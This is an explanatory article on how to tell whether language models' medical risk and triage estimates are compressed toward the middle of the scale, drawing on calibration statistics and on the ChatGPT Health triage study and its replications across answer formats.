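# Compression Toward the Middle in Language Models' Risk Estimates

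## What calibration means and how to recognise compression

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer many questions about risk, such as whether a chest pain needs an ambulance, how likely a bill is to pass, or whether two medicines are dangerous together. They may answer with a probability or a level of urgency, and either can be systematically wrong. One suspicion is that the models give answers too close to the middle of the scale. A model with this fault might put a risk of 1 in 1,000 at 2%. It might also tell somebody with a medical emergency to see a doctor tomorrow, and send somebody with a mild cold to a clinic.

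Compression is a systematic tendency to give estimates closer to the middle of the scale than the available evidence warrants. An estimate near the middle is often right, because the evidence is often poor. For example, a doctor who has heard only "my stomach hurts" should not be sure of anything. So a count of the serious cases a model got wrong cannot by itself show that its estimates are compressed.

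### Calibration and discrimination

Probabilities are calibrated when they match how often the events happen, so that one in ten of the events given a 10% probability occurs. To check this, an analyst groups the forecasts near 10%, 20%, 30% and so on, and plots the share of events that happened in each group against the stated probability. The resulting calibration curve follows the diagonal if the forecaster is calibrated. If the forecaster's estimates are compressed, the curve is steeper than the diagonal and crosses it somewhere in the middle, because events given 10% happen less often than that and events given 90% happen more often. Tail calibration is calibration measured only among estimates in the tails, the parts of the scale near its ends.

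Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) set out four increasingly strict standards in *Calibration*, a guide for researchers who build risk calculators for patients. The first requires only that the average estimate match the overall event rate. The second also requires that the estimates be neither too extreme nor too moderate. The third requires that the whole calibration curve lie near the diagonal. The fourth, which they regard as utopian, requires that the estimate be right for every combination of patient characteristics. Even for assessing the curve, they cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients who had the event and 200 who did not.

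Calibration is separate from discrimination, which is the ability to give higher estimates to cases where the event occurs than to cases where it doesn't. Discrimination is usually measured by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen case with the event received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. If a well-calibrated forecaster divided every estimate by ten, the estimates would be far too low, but the AUROC would be unchanged because the ranking would stay the same.

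Poor calibration can change how many people are offered treatment, even when a model ranks patients well. Van Calster and colleagues describe a validation study of two British heart disease risk calculators on two million patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2-2011, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated risk. With a 20% risk threshold for treatment, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for the well-calibrated QRISK2.

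### The logit and the slope test

Ordinary percentages are a poor ruler for errors near 0 and 1. The difference between 0.1% and 2% looks trivial beside the difference between 50% and 70%, yet a person deciding whether to take a drug with a fatal side effect would care about it far more. Statisticians therefore often work with the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

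The logit of 50% is 0, that of 90% is 2.20, that of 99% is 4.60 and that of 99.9% is 6.91. The logits of 10%, 1% and 0.1% are the negatives of the last three. The logit scale therefore spreads out probabilities near 0% and 100%. A model that answers 2% when the true risk is 0.1% overstates the odds by a factor of about 20, and on the logit scale that error is about as large as answering 95% when the true risk is 50%.

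The logit also gives a compact test for compression. The analyst takes many forecasts p with known outcomes and fits the line

logit P(event) = a × logit(p) + b

where P(event) is how often events with that forecast really happen. The number a is the calibration slope, the factor by which the stated logits must be multiplied to match the outcomes. A calibrated forecaster has a = 1 and b = 0. A slope above 1 means that the estimates need stretching, which is compression, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme, which is overconfidence. The number b picks up a general tendency to aim too low (b positive) or too high (b negative).

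Suppose that events given a 90% probability happen 97% of the time and events given 10% happen 3% of the time. The logit of 97% is 3.48 and the logit of 90% is 2.20, a ratio of about 1.6. The low end gives the same ratio, so a is about 1.6 and b is zero. If the same line held further out, events given 1% would happen roughly once in 1,500 cases. Using the same equation to correct forecasts is called Platt scaling.

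Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, applied the test to 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket. A contract on these exchanges pays one dollar if an event happens, so traders commonly read a price of 70 cents as a 70% chance. On Kalshi, political prices had slopes as high as 1.83, and at that slope a price of 70 cents corresponds to a chance of about 83%. Weather prices in the last hour before closing were too extreme, with a slope of 0.69, so 70 cents meant about 64%. Le also fitted a more flexible curve, which assumes only that higher prices never go with lower chances, and got similar results. A price of 75 cents meant about 89% in politics and 69% in weather. Prices on the same exchange can therefore be compressed on one subject and too extreme on another.

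The slope is a summary, though, and it can miss compression in estimates of rare dangers. Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 because a one-cent change near the ends moves the logit a long way. That is sensible for markets, but it means the slope describes the range from 5% to 95%, and we can only guess whether the line continues to 1 in 1,000. Van Calster and colleagues add that even a slope near 1 with an intercept near 0 does not guarantee a curve close to the diagonal, so a forecaster could be well calibrated over most of the range and badly compressed in the tails.

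When b is zero, compression pulls estimates toward 50%, but it can also pull them toward other values. For a disease that affects 10% of patients, overly cautious estimates would naturally fall near the base rate, which is how often the event occurs in the population that the case comes from. In the equation, estimates are right on average at the point where logit(p) = −b / (a − 1). When a is above 1, they are too high below that point and too low above it. With a = 1.6 and b = 1.32, the point is 10%, and the forecaster's estimates are compressed toward it even though it is far from the middle of the 0 to 100% scale.

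### Urgency scales and their ends

Many medical tests of language models use an ordered scale of urgency instead of probabilities. The scales are like those hospitals use for triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. Most American emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level I for the most critically ill to level V for the least. Each test case has a reference label, which is the level experts assigned to it. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the reference label indicates, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care. The model must often pick one option from a fixed list, a format called forced choice.

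Because a triage scale has a top and a bottom, random errors alone can produce a pattern that looks like compression. Suppose a nurse places 80% of patients correctly and misplaces the rest by one level, as often up as down. In the middle of the scale, these errors cancel out. But patients who belong in level I cannot be placed any higher, so every error about them is under-triage, and likewise every error about level V patients is over-triage. The nurse's average ratings at both ends are therefore slightly closer to the middle than the true levels, even though the nurse has no tendency to favour the middle. Since errors on level I emergencies can only be under-triage, their number and size matter, not their direction.

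The effect reverses when an analyst sorts patients by the level they were assigned. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, did this for 5.3 million visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California. They defined mistakes by what happened afterwards, such as whether a patient needed a life-saving treatment within the hour or used fewer than two kinds of tests and treatments. Under these definitions, any mistake with a patient whom the nurse put in level I was over-triage, and any mistake with a patient put in level V was under-triage. The pattern is the opposite when patients are sorted by their true level.

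Their results also show how easily a crowded middle can be mistaken for compression. Nurses put 61.4% of patients in level III and fewer than 1% in each of levels I and V, but their errors were closer to a general lean toward caution than to a pull toward the middle from both ends. By the study's definitions, 28.9% of visits involved over-triage and 3.3% under-triage, a ratio of nearly nine to one. The 3.3% needs careful reading because it is a share of all visits. Among critically ill patients, triage missed about a third. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the nurses, because it assumes they knew on arrival which treatments each patient would turn out to need.

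### Grouping by the truth and grouping by the estimate

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases. The tool recommended the right level of care for 48% of emergencies and 35% of nonurgent cases, and did better on the cases in between. A small calculation shows that this pattern does not by itself show compression.

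In a hypothetical population of patients, true severity follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so about one patient in forty lies above 2. A judge sees only a reading, which equals the true severity plus random noise with a variance of 1. The readings therefore have a variance of 2, half from real differences between patients and half from noise. On average, only half of any departure from 0 is real, so the best estimate of a patient's severity is half the reading. This estimate has a mean squared error of 0.5, compared with 1 for the raw reading.

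Patients whose true severity is 2 have readings that average 2, so the judge's estimates for them average 1. Someone who knew the true severities and looked only at these patients would conclude that the judge underestimates serious illness by half. But the patients to whom the judge gave an estimate of 1 all had readings of 2, and their true severity averages 1, as estimated. The judge is calibrated and could not do better with the evidence available.

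One worse judge reports the raw reading without halving it, and another, who is truly compressed, reports a quarter of it.

| What the judge reports | Average report for patients of true severity 2 | Average true severity of patients given a report of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The full reading | 2 | 0.5 |
| Half the reading | 1 | 1 |
| A quarter of the reading | 0.5 | 2 |

Grouping by the truth, as in the middle column, makes the judge who reports the raw reading look perfectly calibrated. That judge is overconfident, because patients given a report of 1 have a true severity of only 0.5. Grouping by the estimate, as in the last column, correctly shows which judge is calibrated and which is compressed.

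The errors on severe patients can still do harm. Halving the reading is the best method for the population as a whole, but for patients of severity 2 it gives a mean squared error of 1.25, against 1 for the raw reading. That may be a good reason to send people to hospital at a lower estimated severity, but it doesn't show that the estimates are too close to the middle.

The answer also depends on which patients are in the population. Suppose a test includes many more obvious emergencies and trivial complaints than a clinic would see, so that the variance of true severity is 4. The best estimate is now four fifths of the reading. A judge who still halves the reading, which was right for the clinic, is compressed on the test, and cases given an estimate of 1 have an average severity of 1.6. Designers of test sets for language models usually want every level well represented, and the model is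 not given the proportions. This difference between populations could by itself produce some apparent compression.

Psychologists ran into the same puzzle decades ago. Studies that compared people's stated probabilities with objective ones found people underconfident, while studies of how often people were right at each level of stated confidence found them overconfident. Erev and colleagues (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data, depending on how they grouped it. They then reproduced both with a model in which people's judgments are sound but random error affects their reports. The arithmetic above also produces both results. If a judge reports three quarters of the reading, patients of severity 2 receive an average report of 1.5, which looks underconfident, but patients given 1.5 have an average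 severity of only 1, which looks overconfident.

*A general framework for forecast verification* (Murphy and Winkler, 1987) formalises this distinction for weather forecasting. It describes two ways to analyse a record of forecasts and observations, which are to ask what happened given each forecast and to ask what the forecasts were given each outcome. Calibration concerns the first question. The second is also useful, but for yes-or-no events it makes even a faultless forecaster look too cautious. If half of all cases carry an 80% chance and half a 20% chance, and the forecaster says so each time, the average forecast among the events that happened is 68%, even though nobody could have justifiably forecast 100% in advance.

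Human judgments do shift toward the middle. *Experimental Studies in Judgment* (Hollingworth, 1913) reprinted a 1910 article on this effect, which the article called the central tendency of judgment. When people judge a series of weights, lengths or durations, they underestimate the large ones and overestimate the small ones. The neutral point, where they did neither, lay near the middle of whatever series the experimenter used and moved when the series changed. People made no considerable error of this sort when they judged things outside any series. In the experiments on the size of cardboard squares, a general tendency to overestimate size masked the effect.

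More recent work treats the habit as partly sensible. *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation* explains it as a weighted average of what the eye reports and what past experience suggests, with the weight on past experience equal to

w = (1/σ²ₚ) / (1/σ²ₚ + 1/σ²ₗ)

where σ²ₚ is the variance of what experience leads one to expect and σ²ₗ that of the sensory evidence. With both variances at 1 the weight is one half, as for the judge who halves the reading. The pull toward the mean biases individual judgments and can still reduce the total error. A reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study, in its *Peer Review File*, wrote of "central tendency bias" in the tool's answers. The resemblance is fair enough as a description, but it leaves open whether the pull went further than the evidence justified.

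### Four patterns that look alike

Besides compression, three other faults can make a model's risk estimates look too low in serious cases. The table shows each fault on its own, for events that happen half the time overall. The shift shown is toward estimates that are too low.

| Pattern | Events given 10% happen | Events given 90% happen | Slope a | Intercept b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 3% | 97% | 1.6 | 0 |
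| Shift of all estimates downward | 33% | 98% | 1 | 1.5 |
| Overconfidence | 25% | 75% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Failure to tell cases apart | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Compression and a downward shift both make a model understate large risks, so they are almost impossible to distinguish at the high end (97% against 98%). They differ clearly only at the low end, where a compressed model overstates small risks and a model that has shifted downward understates them. A study that tests only emergencies therefore cannot establish compression, however many of them the model underestimates. The two faults also need different remedies, since stretching the estimates of a model that has shifted downward would push its estimates of small risks even lower.

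Le calls prices that cluster near 50% "underconfident", whereas in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) use the word for probabilities that are generally too low. They gave models the results of biological experiments and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true, for example that a certain drug raises the activity of a certain gene in a line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true by design. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked them fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74, but the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was around 25 percentage points. This error was mainly a downward shift rather than compression toward the middle. The models changed their probabilities in response to new evidence by more than the outcomes justified, whereas an overly cautious forecaster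 would be expected to change them too little. A two-parameter correction on the logit scale reduced the gap to about 3 points or less and left the ranking practically unchanged. The shift may be partly due to the test's even split of true and false hypotheses, since telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) gives an example of overconfidence from a test on 300 Kalshi questions. Events that Claude Opus 4.5 gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time. A line through those two points on the logit scale has a slope of about 0.4. The groups are small (36 and 20 forecasts), so the exact slope means little, but the forecasts were too extreme at both ends, which is the opposite of compression.

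In Nel's table, GPT-5.2 gave just one forecast below 50%, although only 40% of the questions resolved "yes". The instructions asked for the probability of "yes", but the model may well have misunderstood them and reported its confidence in its own answer, whether yes or no. If so, the table counts a confident, correct "no" as a confident, wrong "yes", which accounts for part of the apparent overconfidence.

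Failure to tell cases apart is the easiest of the four to mistake for compression. A model that guesses at random across the whole range has a slope near 0 and looks very overconfident. A model that gives every case the base rate is technically calibrated but useless. On a five-level urgency scale, a model that always picks the middle level scores 100% on the middle cases and 0% on those at the ends. It appears to judge ordinary cases well and extreme ones badly, even though it ignores the details of every case. Stretching its estimates away from the middle would not help, because they are all the same. The slope therefore has to be accompanied by a measure of ranking, such as the AUROC.

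Real systems often mix the patterns. Van Calster and colleagues describe a calculator for coronary artery disease that researchers built on patients from 18 centres and then tested on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. It overstated risk in general (intercept −1.04), its estimates were too extreme (slope 0.63), and its AUROC was a middling 0.69. A language model could similarly combine a shift toward caution with some compression. Hollingworth's observers showed both effects when they overestimated nearly every square but were still drawn toward the middle of the series.

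## The ChatGPT Health triage test and the effect of answer format

The best-known evidence for compression in a language model's judgments of urgency comes from a test of ChatGPT Health. OpenAI launched the tool on 7 January 2026, and Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested it from 9 to 11 January. *Nature Medicine* published the results on 23 February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who took no part in the study, called language models "least safe at the clinical extremes" in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026). The accuracy figures fit that description, but most of the missed emergencies came from a single asthma scenario, and in a later replication on other models, the miss rate depended heavily on how the model had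 to answer.

### How the test worked

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only the patient's symptoms and history, and the other added objective data such as laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings. They ran each of these 60 versions in 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and gender, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses, each from a new conversation.

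The tool had to choose one of four levels: monitor at home (A), see a doctor in the next few weeks (B), see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours (C), or go to the emergency department now (D). It also had to give a short explanation and a confidence from 0 to 100%. The prompt required it to use only the information in the message, and to choose a level even if it would normally ask questions first.

Three physicians set the reference labels, working independently from published guidelines. They agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 (1 is perfect agreement). They assigned a single level to half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, the "edge cases". The tool stayed within the accepted range in 96% of edge-case responses, but this is weak evidence about compression. In most edge cases, including suspected appendicitis, both C (a visit within two days)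 and D (the emergency department) counted as correct.

### Accuracy at each level

The headline figures therefore come from the 30 vignettes with a single correct level.

| Reference label | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: home | 8 | 128 | 45 (35.2%) | not possible | 83 |
| B: doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 119 (93.0%) | 8 | 1 |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 123 (76.9%) | 2 | 35 |
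| D: emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 31 (48.4%) | 33 | not possible |

The figures of 35% and 48% are accuracies, although some press reports gave them as error rates. The tool under-triaged about half of the emergencies, but only 43 of the 480 responses in the table (9%) were under-triage, and over-triage was nearly three times as common. Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds* wrongly told its readers, who are British doctors, that the tool under-triaged more than half of all the cases it saw. The tool also sent level C patients to the emergency room in 35 responses, although Healthcare Brew (2026) reported that it sent nobody there without an emergency.

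The errors at level A came from four scenarios. The tool recommended a doctor in 31 of 32 responses about a young adult with rectal bleeding, 20 of 32 about palpitations, 19 of 32 about blood in the urine after exercise, and 13 of 32 about a sore throat. It is debatable whether recommending a doctor for rectal bleeding is an error.

In these mild cases, the tool correctly recommended staying at home in 65.6% of responses when it had objective data, but in only 4.7% when it did not. Both versions of a scenario had the same reference label, even though the patient knew much less in one of them. The palpitations, for example, came from a harmless kind of extra heartbeat, which nobody can confirm from a description of symptoms alone. Without objective data, advice to see a doctor may therefore be appropriate, in which case its mismatch with the label is not evidence of poor judgment or compression.

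### Two conditions behind the missed emergencies

The 51.6% miss rate for emergencies (33 of 64) comes from four vignettes describing two patients, one with an asthma attack and one with diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA), a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses.

| Vignette | Missed in the original test |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with objective data | 13 of 16 |
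| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| DKA, with objective data | 5 of 16 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

In all 33 misses the tool chose level C, one step too low. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with partial relief. In the version with data, blood oxygen was slightly low and carbon dioxide slightly raised, a combination that Ramaswamy and colleagues regard as a warning of respiratory failure. The tool often identified the danger but cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. In the DKA case it named the right illness but called it "early or mild" and advised a visit within 24 to 48 hours. It therefore identified the illness but underestimated how soon the patient needed care. Girish Nadkarni, a senior author, similarly said in OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) that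 the trouble came in complicated scenarios with an "element of time".

A referee for the journal worried that four vignettes were too few to support the paper's main claim. In response, the team tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction), bacterial meningitis, and a tear in the body's main artery. The tool sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The team ran these tests on 27 January, so OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. Pooling the new results with those for the original emergencies lowers the miss rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate estimates how often the tool misses emergencies among its real users, because both depend on the mix of obvious and subtle cases the researchers chose.

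The same referee pointed out that the 16 variants hardly changed the answers, so the 960 responses were not 960 independent tests. This objection is strongest for the emergencies. Testing 16 near-copies of one asthma case mostly shows that the tool treats that case consistently, and four vignettes are far too few to estimate a miss rate.

### Reassuring relatives and stated confidence

One of the 16-way manipulations, a remark from family or friends playing down the symptoms, did affect the tool's recommendations in edge cases. The recommendation differed from the baseline answer in 13.3% of responses with the remark and 3.3% without it, and the odds of a change were nearly 12 times as high with it. Only 21 of all 40 changes were toward less urgent care, so the remarks seem to have made borderline answers less stable more than they made them milder. In clear cases that needed care within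 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the remark (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The tool's stated confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. It averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, and it had no clear relation to accuracy once Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed for differences between vignettes. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports a similar problem in other chatbots, which rated their confidence as high in all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged.

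The team also examined a banner that directs users to a suicide crisis line. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared more reliably for a patient who had no method in mind than for patients who had thought of one. This may be the study's most worrying result, but it has little to do with compression, because the banner either appears or doesn't, and its appearance seemed unrelated to how serious the case was.

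### The explanation the referee offered

The idea that the tool has central tendency bias was added to the paper during peer review. The first referee wrote that this bias and the missed emergencies "likely reflect expected training-data distributional properties", meaning that the model probably judges extreme cases worse because it saw fewer of them than ordinary ones in training. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues added to their discussion that the pattern "implicates central tendency bias as a dominant failure mode", possibly because training data underrepresent clinical extremes.

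They did not test this explanation, and their supplementary cases fit it badly. Strokes, meningitis and anaphylaxis are also clinical extremes, and the tool recognised every one. The explanation could be narrowed to early or unusual presentations of emergencies, which may well be rarer in medical writing than classic ones. But early or unusual presentations could appear anywhere on the scale, so their rarity would give no particular reason to expect a pull toward the middle.

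The third referee asked whether the team had tried other prompts, and suggested letting the tool answer freely and then mapping its answers to the four levels. The team had tried no other prompts. They kept the forced choice because it makes scoring reproducible, but acknowledged that it cannot capture hedged advice. They also argued that their tidy vignettes gave the tool the best possible conditions, so its error rate with real patients would probably be at least as high.

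OpenAI made much the same objection as the referee. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". A spokesperson told Medical Economics that OpenAI had built the tool for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and was still improving it before a wider release. OpenAI has an obvious interest in saying this, but researchers can partly check the claim by changing the format and keeping the patient the same.

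### The same cases in four formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, did so with six other models. ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they work, so they used two models each from OpenAI (GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6) and Google (Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro). They presented each of the 60 vignettes in four formats, using the reference variant, which has no reassuring relatives and no obstacles to care.

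The first format was the original prompt, unchanged. For the second, a language model rewrote the vignette as a message a patient might send, keeping the same facts, and the tested models answered in prose. A physician checked all the rewrites, and the team replaced eight that had changed the content or the urgency. The third format kept the original wording but removed the instructions about how to answer, so the models again replied in prose. The fourth used the patient's message but told the models to answer with only one letter. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each assigned the prose answers to triage levels, and the team averaged their ratings.

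The table shows how many times the models recommended the emergency department for each emergency patient. A range means the two graders scored the same answers differently.

| | Original prompt | Patient's message, prose answer | Original wording, prose answer | Patient's message, one letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DKA, with data | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| DKA, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3–6 of 12 | 1–5 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
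| Asthma, with data | 12 of 12 | 7–8 of 12 | 5–6 of 6 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 1 of 6 | 2 of 12 |
| Emergencies under-triaged | 16.7% | 50.0% | 35.4% | 20.8% |
| Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | 81.8% | 78.7% | 80.6% | 84.4% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six percentage points across the formats, but the miss rate for emergencies was three times as high in the worst format as in the best. The results give mixed support to the claim that real-world error rates are at least as high as those measured with tidy prompts. Patients' messages produced the best overall accuracy when the models had to answer with a letter and the worst when they answered in prose.

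The 51.6% from the original study pools all 16 variants, so it isn't comparable to these rates. ChatGPT Health missed one of the four emergency reference vignettes, while the six models missed 17% with the same prompt, which is hardly a difference with so few cases. On all 60 reference vignettes, ChatGPT Health's accuracy was 80.0%, also close to the six models' accuracy.

### How conditional advice counts as a miss

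Reading the prose answers casts doubt on whether their 50% miss rate confirms the original finding. When a patient with type 1 diabetes described the symptoms of DKA without test results, the models typically replied that this looked like DKA and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check.

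Fraile Navarro and colleagues told the graders to score the main recommendation and ignore advice about contingencies. The main recommendation here is to see a doctor today, but the scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "now". The graders often chose "within 24–48 hours", which is level C, and the answer was scored as a miss because the case was level D. In the third format, one grader counted one of the six answers about this patient as emergency advice, while the other counted five.

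Whether the patient would have come to harm may depend on how much of the advice they remembered. One condition the models set for going to the emergency department was a glucose reading above 250. In the version of this case with laboratory results, the patient's glucose is 320, so a patient who checked it and followed the advice would go. A patient who remembered only "see a doctor today" might not, and neither scoring method measures how many would. The models' answer sends the patient to the emergency department under one condition and to an ordinary doctor under another, and it becomes a middling estimate only when a grader has to reduce it to a single letter.

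By a keyword count, 60% of the prose answers to patients' messages made emergency care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% asked the patient a question. Of the 48 answers to emergencies, 34 were conditional. All 48 verdicts that counted as misses in this format were level C, one level below D. When the models had to answer the same messages with a single letter, they chose D for the DKA patient every time.

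The models wrote their prose answers and their letter answers separately, so they may have made different recommendations in the two formats rather than expressing the same recommendation differently. Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their comparison shows that the measured miss rate depends on the format, but not how much of the rate is due to the format and how much to poor judgment.

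### The dispute over the asthma label

The models failed the symptoms-only asthma case in every format, but its reference label is in doubt. The original team created this version by removing the oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing measurements from the vignette, but kept the emergency label that those measurements helped to justify. A physician on the replication team did not think the case needed the emergency department. The patient can speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The models typically advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department.

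This physician also audited 24 prose answers, chosen to include many hard ones. On 15 contested answers, the physician always agreed with at least one grader about what the model had recommended, but the physician's own view of the right level fell within the reference range for only 6. So some of the models' apparent errors are disagreements between doctors. This suggests that close agreement among three colleagues who consulted the same guidelines may make the labels look more settled than they are. But one physician's dissent does not overturn labels on which three others agreed almost perfectly, especially when that physician belongs to a team that is criticising the test.

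### An asthma experiment and a withdrawn conclusion

Before this replication, the same group had run a smaller study with 17 of its own scenarios, which language models wrote under a physician's direction. In one experiment, on a different asthma case, five models each answered 25 times by choosing a letter and 25 times in prose.

| Model | Emergency care, forced choice | Emergency care, prose |
|---|---|---|
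| GPT-5.2 | 4 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

Three of the models missed the emergency at least three times in four when they had to pick a letter, but never missed it when they answered in prose. Across the whole study, accuracy rose from 63.6% with exam-style prompts to 70.1% with patients' messages and prose answers. The group titled the first version of its paper *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* and argued that natural interaction restores the models' performance.

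The replication on the original vignettes found the opposite, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their conclusion. They wrote that it is "not supported in general form" and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability". The first study had changed several things at once, including the instructions the models received before the patient's message, and some of its messages left out measurements. A forced choice produced misses in the group's own asthma case but prevented them in the original DKA case, so it doesn't generally make models look worse. It also doesn't reliably push answers toward the middle.

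Instructions can change the results by a similar amount. In a single run, the group asked models to consider separately how serious a condition is and how soon the patient needs care. GPT-5.3 Instant reached 90.0%, the highest accuracy in the paper, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66.7%.

The replication has other limits, most of them stated in the paper. It tested models and not the ChatGPT Health product, one physician did all the checking, and nobody answered the models' questions. The statistical tests treat related vignettes as independent. The choice of reference variant, which includes no reassuring remark from relatives, may also matter. When the group ran all 16 variants of the two symptoms-only emergencies, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for DKA in 8 of 8 responses without a reassuring remark and 1 of 8 with one. For asthma, the figures were 5 of 8 and 2 of 8. GPT-5.2 recommended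 emergency care every time. So relatives who play down the symptoms can make at least one model miss an emergency it would otherwise recognise, contrary to what the original study found for clear cases. A replication without such remarks would not detect this effect.

### Where the format acts inside the network

If the format changes a model's answer, it might change how the model interprets the case, or only how it turns that interpretation into an answer. To find out which, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of three small open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* They used the same 60 cases and compared a forced choice of letter with a prose answer.

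Which format gave higher accuracy depended on the model. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored 55.0% with letters and 71.7% in prose, while the larger Gemma 3 12B scored 81.7% with letters and 71.7% in prose. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B also did somewhat worse in prose, though the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which level, Gemma 3 4B's accuracy with letters rose to 69.8%, so most of its shortfall with letters came from the particular layout of the options. Its typical error was to choose "in the next few weeks" when the right answer was "within 24–48 hours", which moves the answer across the middle of the scale toward the mild end.

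The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect emergencies from the models' internal activity. While the models read the case, the classifier ranked emergencies above other cases almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.95 and 1.00. At the last point before the model chose a letter, the AUROC had fallen to 0.87 for Gemma 3 4B, 0.84 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 for Qwen, which is little better than guessing. Components that respond to medical content were active during the case but inactive at this last point. In both Gemma models, the components that respond most strongly to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the measurable direct influence on the choice of letter.

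This is consistent with the format acting when the model chooses its answer, but the evidence is weaker than it seems. These models process text from left to right, and the answer instructions come after the case, so a model's internal activity while it reads the case is necessarily identical in both formats. The classifier's performance also dropped about as much before a prose answer (to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49), so the drop alone cannot explain why the two formats lead to different answers. When the researchers altered the components associated with the format in Gemma 3 4B, at most 2 of its 60 answers changed. They therefore describe their findings as correlates of the format effect, not its cause. The study does establish that information about urgency can be present in a network without reaching the answer, so a wrong letter is poor evidence that the model failed to recognise how serious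 the case was.

### Which of the four patterns fits

The two inner levels of the original test are more informative than the ends, since the tool can rate a case at level B or C either too high or too low. ChatGPT Health made 46 errors on these cases, and 43 of them were toward the ends of the scale. It told 8 level B patients who needed a doctor within weeks to stay home, and it sent 35 level C patients who could have waited a day to the emergency department. Compression would have caused mostly the opposite errors, with B cases rated too high and C cases rated too low.

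That count is limited evidence, because a single scenario supplied 22 of the 35. The patient had Bell's palsy, a weakness of one side of the face that can look like a stroke, so the tool's caution is understandable. Still, a pull toward the middle would have been easiest to see in this count, which shows the opposite tendency.

The evidence at the top of the scale is mixed. The tool rated 52% of the original emergencies too low and 22% of the level C cases too high, which suggests some downward pull. But when the four textbook emergencies are included, the first figure falls to 17%, below the second. At the bottom of the scale, compression and general caution explain the over-triage of mild cases equally well. General caution explains more of the data overall, because outside the asthma and DKA cases the tool rated patients too high 119 times and too low 10 times. Of the four patterns, the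 results most closely match a shift of all estimates in one direction, in this case upward.

Neither of the other two patterns fits well. A tool that could not distinguish between cases would not have recognised all 128 textbook emergencies. Overconfidence could explain the errors toward the extremes on the middle levels, but not the many mild cases that the tool rated too high. In the replication, neither direction of error dominated overall. The six models' prose answers received 170 verdicts of over-triage and 137 of under-triage. Over-triage was more than twice as common as under-triage with objective data, but the two were nearly equal without it.

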